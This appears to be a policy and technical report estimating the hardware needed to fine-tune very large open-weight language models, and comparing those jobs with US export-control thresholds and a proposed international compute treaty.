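Published runs on large models mostly use hundreds of datacenter chips, but that doesn't show the jobs needed them. The operators usually had the chips already and wanted results quickly. To tell whether a job would have been impossible without them or only slower, an analyst has to compare the chips' memory with what the job needs and estimate how long other hardware would take.

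### Full fine-tuning at 671B and above

*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by a maintainer of the training framework verl, gives the clearest stated minimum. It reports that full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 Thinking takes at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each, 256 to train the model and 32 to generate answers. At 16 bytes per parameter, the state of a 1.04T model takes up 16.6 TB of the training chips' combined 20.5 TB, which leaves little room for anything else. But the 288-chip minimum assumes sequences of about 4,000 tokens and no offloading to host memory.

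Moving the optimizer to host memory greatly reduces the number of GPUs needed. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025) puts the minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3 at 96 H20s, in 12 servers. In its benchmark, the job used 66 GB of memory per GPU and about 1.5 TB of host memory per server. Each update took 1,700 seconds, or about 50 updates a day, with 1,050 seconds of each update spent generating answers. The H20 is outside entry 3A090, although NVIDIA needs a licence to send it to China.

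ScienceOne AI's *DeepSeek 671B SFT Guide* describes full fine-tuning of the same model on a cluster of 32 servers, each with eight H100s and 2 TB of RAM. Those 256 GPUs have almost twice the memory needed to hold the model's 10.7 TB state. verl's users can do a harder job on 96 slower chips, so the larger cluster was convenient but not necessary.

Any such minimum depends partly on the software. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports cutting the memory for training DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 GB to under 80 GB per GPU. The reduction came from recomputing some activations, moving others to host memory, and storing Adam's averages in 16 bits, among other changes. Each GPU's share of the job, previously too large for an H200, now fits on an 80 GB A100.

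Fine-tuning can also take little computing. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours to train, including 2.664 million for pretraining, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*. Post-training, the stage most like fine-tuning, took only about 5,000 H800-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That work would take under three hours on the 2,048 H800s that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes, or about two weeks on 96 H20s running at the same share of peak speed.

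Workstation cards outside 3A090 could probably do this job as well. One layer of DeepSeek-V3 has up to 11.5B parameters, and its 16-bit weights and gradients take up to 46 GB. A 72 GB RTX PRO 5000 can hold that with room for activations. At one layer per card, the model would need 61 cards in eight servers, each with about 1 TB of host memory for the optimizer. At 20% of their peak speed, the cards would process about 14,000 tokens per second, and the servers would need to exchange less than 2 gigabits per second in each direction. Nobody seems to have published such a run, and getting the software to work would take a lot of effort.

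Kimi K3 is much harder to fine-tune on uncontrolled cards. One of its layers has about 30B parameters, so that layer's weights and gradients take 120 GB, more than any uncontrolled card holds. The program would have to split every layer between cards that communicate over PCIe.

*Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute trains all of K3's parameters on B300s, NVIDIA chips with about 270 GB of usable memory each. The training program used to collect all the gradients in host memory before updating any weights. It now updates the weights in pieces, which cuts host memory from 12 bytes per parameter to a little over 8, or about 22 TB. The GPUs still have to hold 5.6 TB of weights, which would fill 21 B300s before any gradients or activations. Feng and Bertoncini don't say how many B300s Applied Compute used.

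Full fine-tuning of K3 is therefore the only example that looks impractical without datacenter chips, but it might not need chips that 3A090 covers. About 120 H20s could hold K3's 16-bit weights and gradients, and H20s have fast NVLink connections between them.

Training only an adapter takes far less memory. HPC-AI, which sells computing time, says low-rank fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 takes at least 24 H100s, or fewer if part of the job moves to the CPU. Those 24 chips have 1.9 TB of memory, and the 16-bit weights take up 1.4 TB, as computed earlier. KVCache-AI did the job with two modified gaming cards and 1.3 TB of host memory, so the 24-H100 minimum applies only to programs that run entirely on GPUs.

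### Continued training on billions of tokens

Training on very large amounts of text is possible without datacenter chips, but it takes much longer. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) continued the training of OLMo 2 7B on up to 50 billion tokens with 64 H100s, and used 16 H100s for the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At 40% of peak speed, 64 H100s would take about a day to train on 50 billion tokens. Four RTX 4090s have trained an 8B model at 9,700 tokens per second, and at that rate the same 50 billion tokens would take two months. Four RTX 4090Ds, which are not export-controlled, would need about a week more.

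The next table does the same for DeepSeek-V3. For the GB300s, NVIDIA's newest chips here, it uses the 1,648 TFLOPS per GPU that NVIDIA reports for pretraining. The H800 speed is DeepSeek's own average. The H20 row uses the 19% utilization that verl measured, and the RTX PRO 5000 row is for the untested design above.

| Hardware | 1 billion tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 5 minutes | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |
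| 256 GB300s | 9 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days |
| 61 RTX PRO 5000s | 19 hours | 16 days | 5 months |
| 96 H20s | 23 hours | 19 days | 6 months |
| Two RTX 4090s and a server CPU, low-rank | 9.5 months | 16 years | 160 years |

So a single machine can't do this job in any useful time, but controlled chips aren't the only alternative. In three months, the 61 workstation cards could process about 110 billion tokens. Most fine-tuning datasets are at least a hundred times smaller than that. To process more than 110 billion tokens in the same time, a user would need many more cards or faster chips.

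### Reinforcement learning for agents

Reinforcement learning on small models doesn't need a large cluster. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, says eight GPUs are enough to train all the parameters of a 14B model while generating its answers on the same chips. They can also train a 30B mixture-of-experts model, though that usually requires splitting the model in more complex ways. Eight 72 GB workstation cards have enough memory for the 14B job.

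Training large models to act over many steps is far more demanding. In Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, 28 servers with a total of 224 H200s train GLM-5, a model of about 744B parameters, on software-engineering tasks. Each update uses 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens and takes less than five minutes. Some attempts last for hours, so one group of GPUs keeps generating text while another trains the model.

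If the average attempt is half the maximum length, one update covers about 17 million tokens. A single GPU that streams a model of this size from host memory could train on at most about 400 tokens per second, by the earlier calculation. Training would then take half a day per update, or seven weeks for 100 updates, not counting generation, which Prime Intellect says is usually the bottleneck. The H200 cluster does 100 updates in about eight hours.

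The 224 H200s have 31.6 TB of memory and the training state needs about 12 TB, so memory alone doesn't explain why so many were used. The extra chips make training faster. Speed matters more for training agents than for other kinds of fine-tuning, because a run that takes months is hard to debug. If any kind of fine-tuning is nearly impossible on slower hardware, it is probably this one.

Adapters reduce the hardware considerably, and the published runs differ widely:

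- Mind Lab, a research group, used 64 H800s to train an adapter on Kimi K2. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports that the results came close to full-parameter training for about 10% of the computing.
- Patronus AI used eight B200s to train an adapter on GLM-5.2, and eight more to generate attempts at a video game. The 4-bit weights at first took about 110 GB per training GPU, and a software fix halved that.
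- LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a run on 64 GB300s, which did 60 updates in 12 hours.
- Sphere-AI-Lab's *Orbit* is a program that trains adapters on models of up to 1.6T parameters with a single server of eight B200s. Its developers, at the SphereLab of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, say they have run it on Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The arithmetic in the K3 run needed only a small part of this hardware's computing power. Each update used 64 answers of up to 4,096 tokens, so the whole run generated and trained on at most 16 million tokens. At peak speed, 64 GB300s could do that arithmetic in about a minute. Most of the 12 hours must have gone to other things, such as reading weights during generation, moving data and waiting for the longest answers.

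Memory doesn't explain the number of chips either. LMSYS trained with 16-bit weights, which took about 155 GiB per GPU at the start, and alternated between training and generation because both wouldn't fit in memory at once. Orbit keeps the frozen weights in 4 or 8 bits throughout. By the earlier estimate, an adapter run on K3's 4-bit weights needs about 1.6 TB plus space for generation, and one server with eight B300s has over 2 TB.

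### Very long sequences

Prime Intellect found that at 131,000 tokens and above, activations take more memory than the parameters, so it divides each sequence between GPUs. Feng and Bertoncini had a similar problem at about 100,000 tokens per GPU, where a simple version of one activation function in K3 stored over 100 GB of intermediate results. They rewrote it to keep only its 16-bit input, which saved about 90 GB and left it needing about 20 GB. The original version wouldn't have fitted on a 96 GB H20 or on any of the workstation cards outside 3A090.

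Training Qwen2.5-72B on one sequence of 131,072 tokens requires storing 172 GB of layer inputs, which also fit in an ordinary server's host memory. The activations of the layer being computed take about another 37 GB, which would fit on a 72 GB card. The job is possible but slow. At the speed an RTX A6000 has sustained in training, one such sequence takes about 36 minutes, so 1,000 documents of that length would take 25 days.

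Training a model to handle longer texts takes more compute than fine-tuning it on a few long documents. Extending V3 from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens took 119,000 H800-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The same work would take nearly a year on 96 H20s if they ran at the same share of their peak speed as the H800s.

### What hosted training shows

Someone adapting a trillion-parameter model doesn't have to own any chips. Fireworks charges about $65 for a small reinforcement learning run on K3, which takes 30 to 60 minutes and involves about 20 updates and 860,000 training tokens. At the same price per token, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $7,600.

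Thinking Machines added Kimi K2 to its training service, Tinker, in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company has since released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975B parameters, and Product Hunt's *Tinker* lists it as available for fine-tuning on the service.

Both services rely on adapters because many customers can then share one copy of the model. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article on Tinker, explains that this spreads the cost of the base model over many runs. The small run on K3 needs so little arithmetic that one RTX A6000 could do the training part in about two hours if it had enough memory to hold the model. The customer therefore pays mainly for a share of a machine with enough memory.

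These offers are good evidence that adapter training on models of this size is routine, but weaker evidence that adapters are good enough, since both companies profit from saying so. Fireworks also sells full-parameter training on dedicated hardware, as does Applied Compute. The services don't show that the job needs controlled chips either, because a provider with many customers has other reasons to buy the fastest ones.

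### Chips from outside the United States

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best-documented alternative to American chips. It has 128 GB of memory and a peak of roughly 750 TFLOPS at 16 bits, about three-quarters of an H100's. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 of them, with 49 TB of memory in total. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6T parameters, so its full training state takes 25.6 TB and would fit in one CloudMatrix384.

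*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on CloudMatrix384 hardware. They wanted it to turn business problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematical models that a program can solve. The training data included specialist text and about 10,000 worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. This is direct evidence that someone can fully fine-tune a model larger than Kimi K2.5 without an American chip.

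The software took a lot of work. With the published training recipe, the chips reached only 11.7% of their peak speed. In the team's profile of a training step, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent on operations. DeepSeek's sparse attention also ran badly, because the chips spent most of its running time fetching scattered data, and their vector units were busy for only about 9.5% of it. The team changed how it divided the model, moved some work between the CPU and the accelerators, and rewrote the slowest operations, partly with an AI agent. These changes raised utilization to 34.2%, a respectable figure on any hardware.

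In 2025, Huawei reported pretraining a 718B model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilization. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to NVIDIA for training. There are fewer public reports of large fine-tuning runs on chips from smaller Chinese makers, so it is hard to judge how much work fine-tuning on them would take.

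The Ascend 910C's TPP is about 12,000, well above the 4,800 limit. In May 2025, BIS warned that Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were probably made in breach of US export rules, and that using them could itself be a violation. So the United States controls these chips too on paper, but in practice it can't stop Huawei from selling them to a Chinese institute. It can only limit how many Huawei makes, through controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Users in China who need datacenter chips therefore no longer necessarily have to use ones whose supply Washington controls.

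### Job sizes and the limit on remote access

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a datacenter gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s. The table compares this threshold with the runs above. The last column shows each total divided by the TPP of one H100.

| Job | Chips | Total TPP | Share of 12,000,000 | H100-equivalents |
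|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RL, DeepSeek-V3 (verl) | 96 H20s | 227,000 | 1.9% | 14 |
| Adapter RL, up to 1.6T (Sphere-AI-Lab) | 8 B200s | 288,000 | 2.4% | 18 |
| Adapter, DeepSeek-V3 (HPC-AI) | 24 H100s | 380,000 | 3.2% | 24 |
| Adapter RL, GLM-5.2 (Patronus AI) | 16 B200s | 576,000 | 4.8% | 36 |
| Adapter RL, Kimi K2 (KrASIA) | 64 H800s | 1.0 million | 8% | 64 |
| Full RL, Kimi K2 Thinking (Jiang) | 288 A100s | 1.4 million | 12% | 91 |
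| Holding the full state of a 1T model | 200 H100s | 3.2 million | 26% | 200 |
| Full RL, GLM-5 (Prime Intellect) | 224 H200s | 3.5 million | 30% | 224 |
| Adapter RL, Kimi K3 (LMSYS) | 64 GB300s | 3.8 million | 32% | 242 |
| Full fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3 (ScienceOne AI) | 256 H100s | 4.1 million | 34% | 256 |
| Holding the full state of Kimi K3 | 560 H100s | 8.9 million | 74% | 560 |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 270% | 2,048 |

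Every adaptation job in the table is below the limit, and only the pretraining run is above it. That fits the rule's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit to keep companies in these countries from remotely using enough computing power to train or run advanced models, not to stop them from adapting existing ones.

The comparison is rough, though, because TPP measures speed, while the number of chips these jobs need often depends on memory, and the ratio of speed to memory varies widely between chips. Holding the 16 TB state of a 1T model takes 3.2 million TPP in H100s, 1.0 million in A100s and only about 400,000 in H20s. The two rows for holding a model's state also understate the TPP needed, because they leave out activations and, for reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers. Offloading reduces the TPP needed, because most of the state can then sit in host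 memory, which has no TPP.

The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips run, so a company could keep 700 H100s busy for a year and do thousands of fine-tuning runs without reaching it. It isn't obvious how to count chips used for hosted training, since customers from many countries may take turns on the same ones. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

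### Job sizes and a proposed treaty

Some treaty proposals would set much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI presents the draft as an example of what governments could agree on.

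The draft would require governments to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, in a declared facility with monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. Slow links therefore wouldn't exempt machines that train one model together.

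The draft also limits the number of operations in a training run. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Such a run would need approval above 10²² operations and would be illegal above 10²³.

Nearly all the adaptation jobs in the table exceed the cluster limit, but the smallest doesn't. Its 96 H20s come to 227,328 TPP, or 14.4 H100-equivalents, so a group could train all 671B parameters of DeepSeek-V3 without any monitoring. Sixteen H200s would also be just within the limit, and their 2.3 TB of memory is enough for an adapter on K3's 4-bit weights.

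The same limit allows more memory with uncontrolled cards than with H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1.3 TB, while 60 of the larger RTX PRO 5000s have 4.3 TB. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other chip features matter, including high-bandwidth memory, but consider speed more important. Prioritizing speed is reasonable if the aim is to prevent large pretraining runs, where arithmetic takes up the time, but it works less well for fine-tuning.

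The limits on operations would rarely affect fine-tuning either. The table shows how many tokens full fine-tuning would have to process to reach each limit, at six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Approval needed above | Illegal above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 billion tokens | 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23 billion | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 billion | 450 billion |
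| Kimi K2.5 | 52 billion | 520 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 billion | 160 billion |

A typical run of 100 million tokens on K3 reaches 1/160 of the first limit. Even the continued training of DeepSeek-V3 on 20 billion tokens would need no approval.

Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. They write that nobody can stop people from using weights already public, and that the limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, the draft's limit for training a new model. They expect the cluster limit might have to fall, for example to 8 H100-equivalents, which would bring the 96 H20s under monitoring. But a limit low enough to catch one workstation training an adapter would cover many ordinary computers.

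### Whether chip controls still slow adaptation down

Supporters of chip controls can accept all these figures and still argue that the controls work. Few projects succeed at the first attempt. In one Patronus AI run, the reward kept collapsing and every standard fix failed. The team solved the problem by removing a term from the training objective. A team that waits half a day for each update will take much longer to find such a problem than one that waits five minutes. Faster chips also let a team compare more datasets, ranks and learning rates, and try larger models. Running the adapted model takes chips too. According to Feng and Bertoncini, generating text quickly with K3 in 4-bit form takes two servers of B300s, so a country would need far more chips to offer such a model to thousands of users than to fine-tune it.

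The opposing argument is that a single adaptation needs little of this. A team can find most of its mistakes on a 7B model with a gaming card, then train the large model once. For a narrow purpose, it may not need the large model. ChatBIT, the Chinese military intelligence system, started from a 13B model that fits on one card. Delay also protects less when the result is permanent, because a finished adapter is often a file of a few gigabytes at most, and anyone with the base model can copy and use it.

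Each argument seems right for a different kind of project. Controls probably do slow down an organization that wants to train large agents, keep improving them and serve many users. They do much less against a small group that wants one model for one task and can wait a few weeks. The published runs don't show how much worse the small group's model would be, since almost nobody has trained the same large model for the same purpose on both kinds of hardware.
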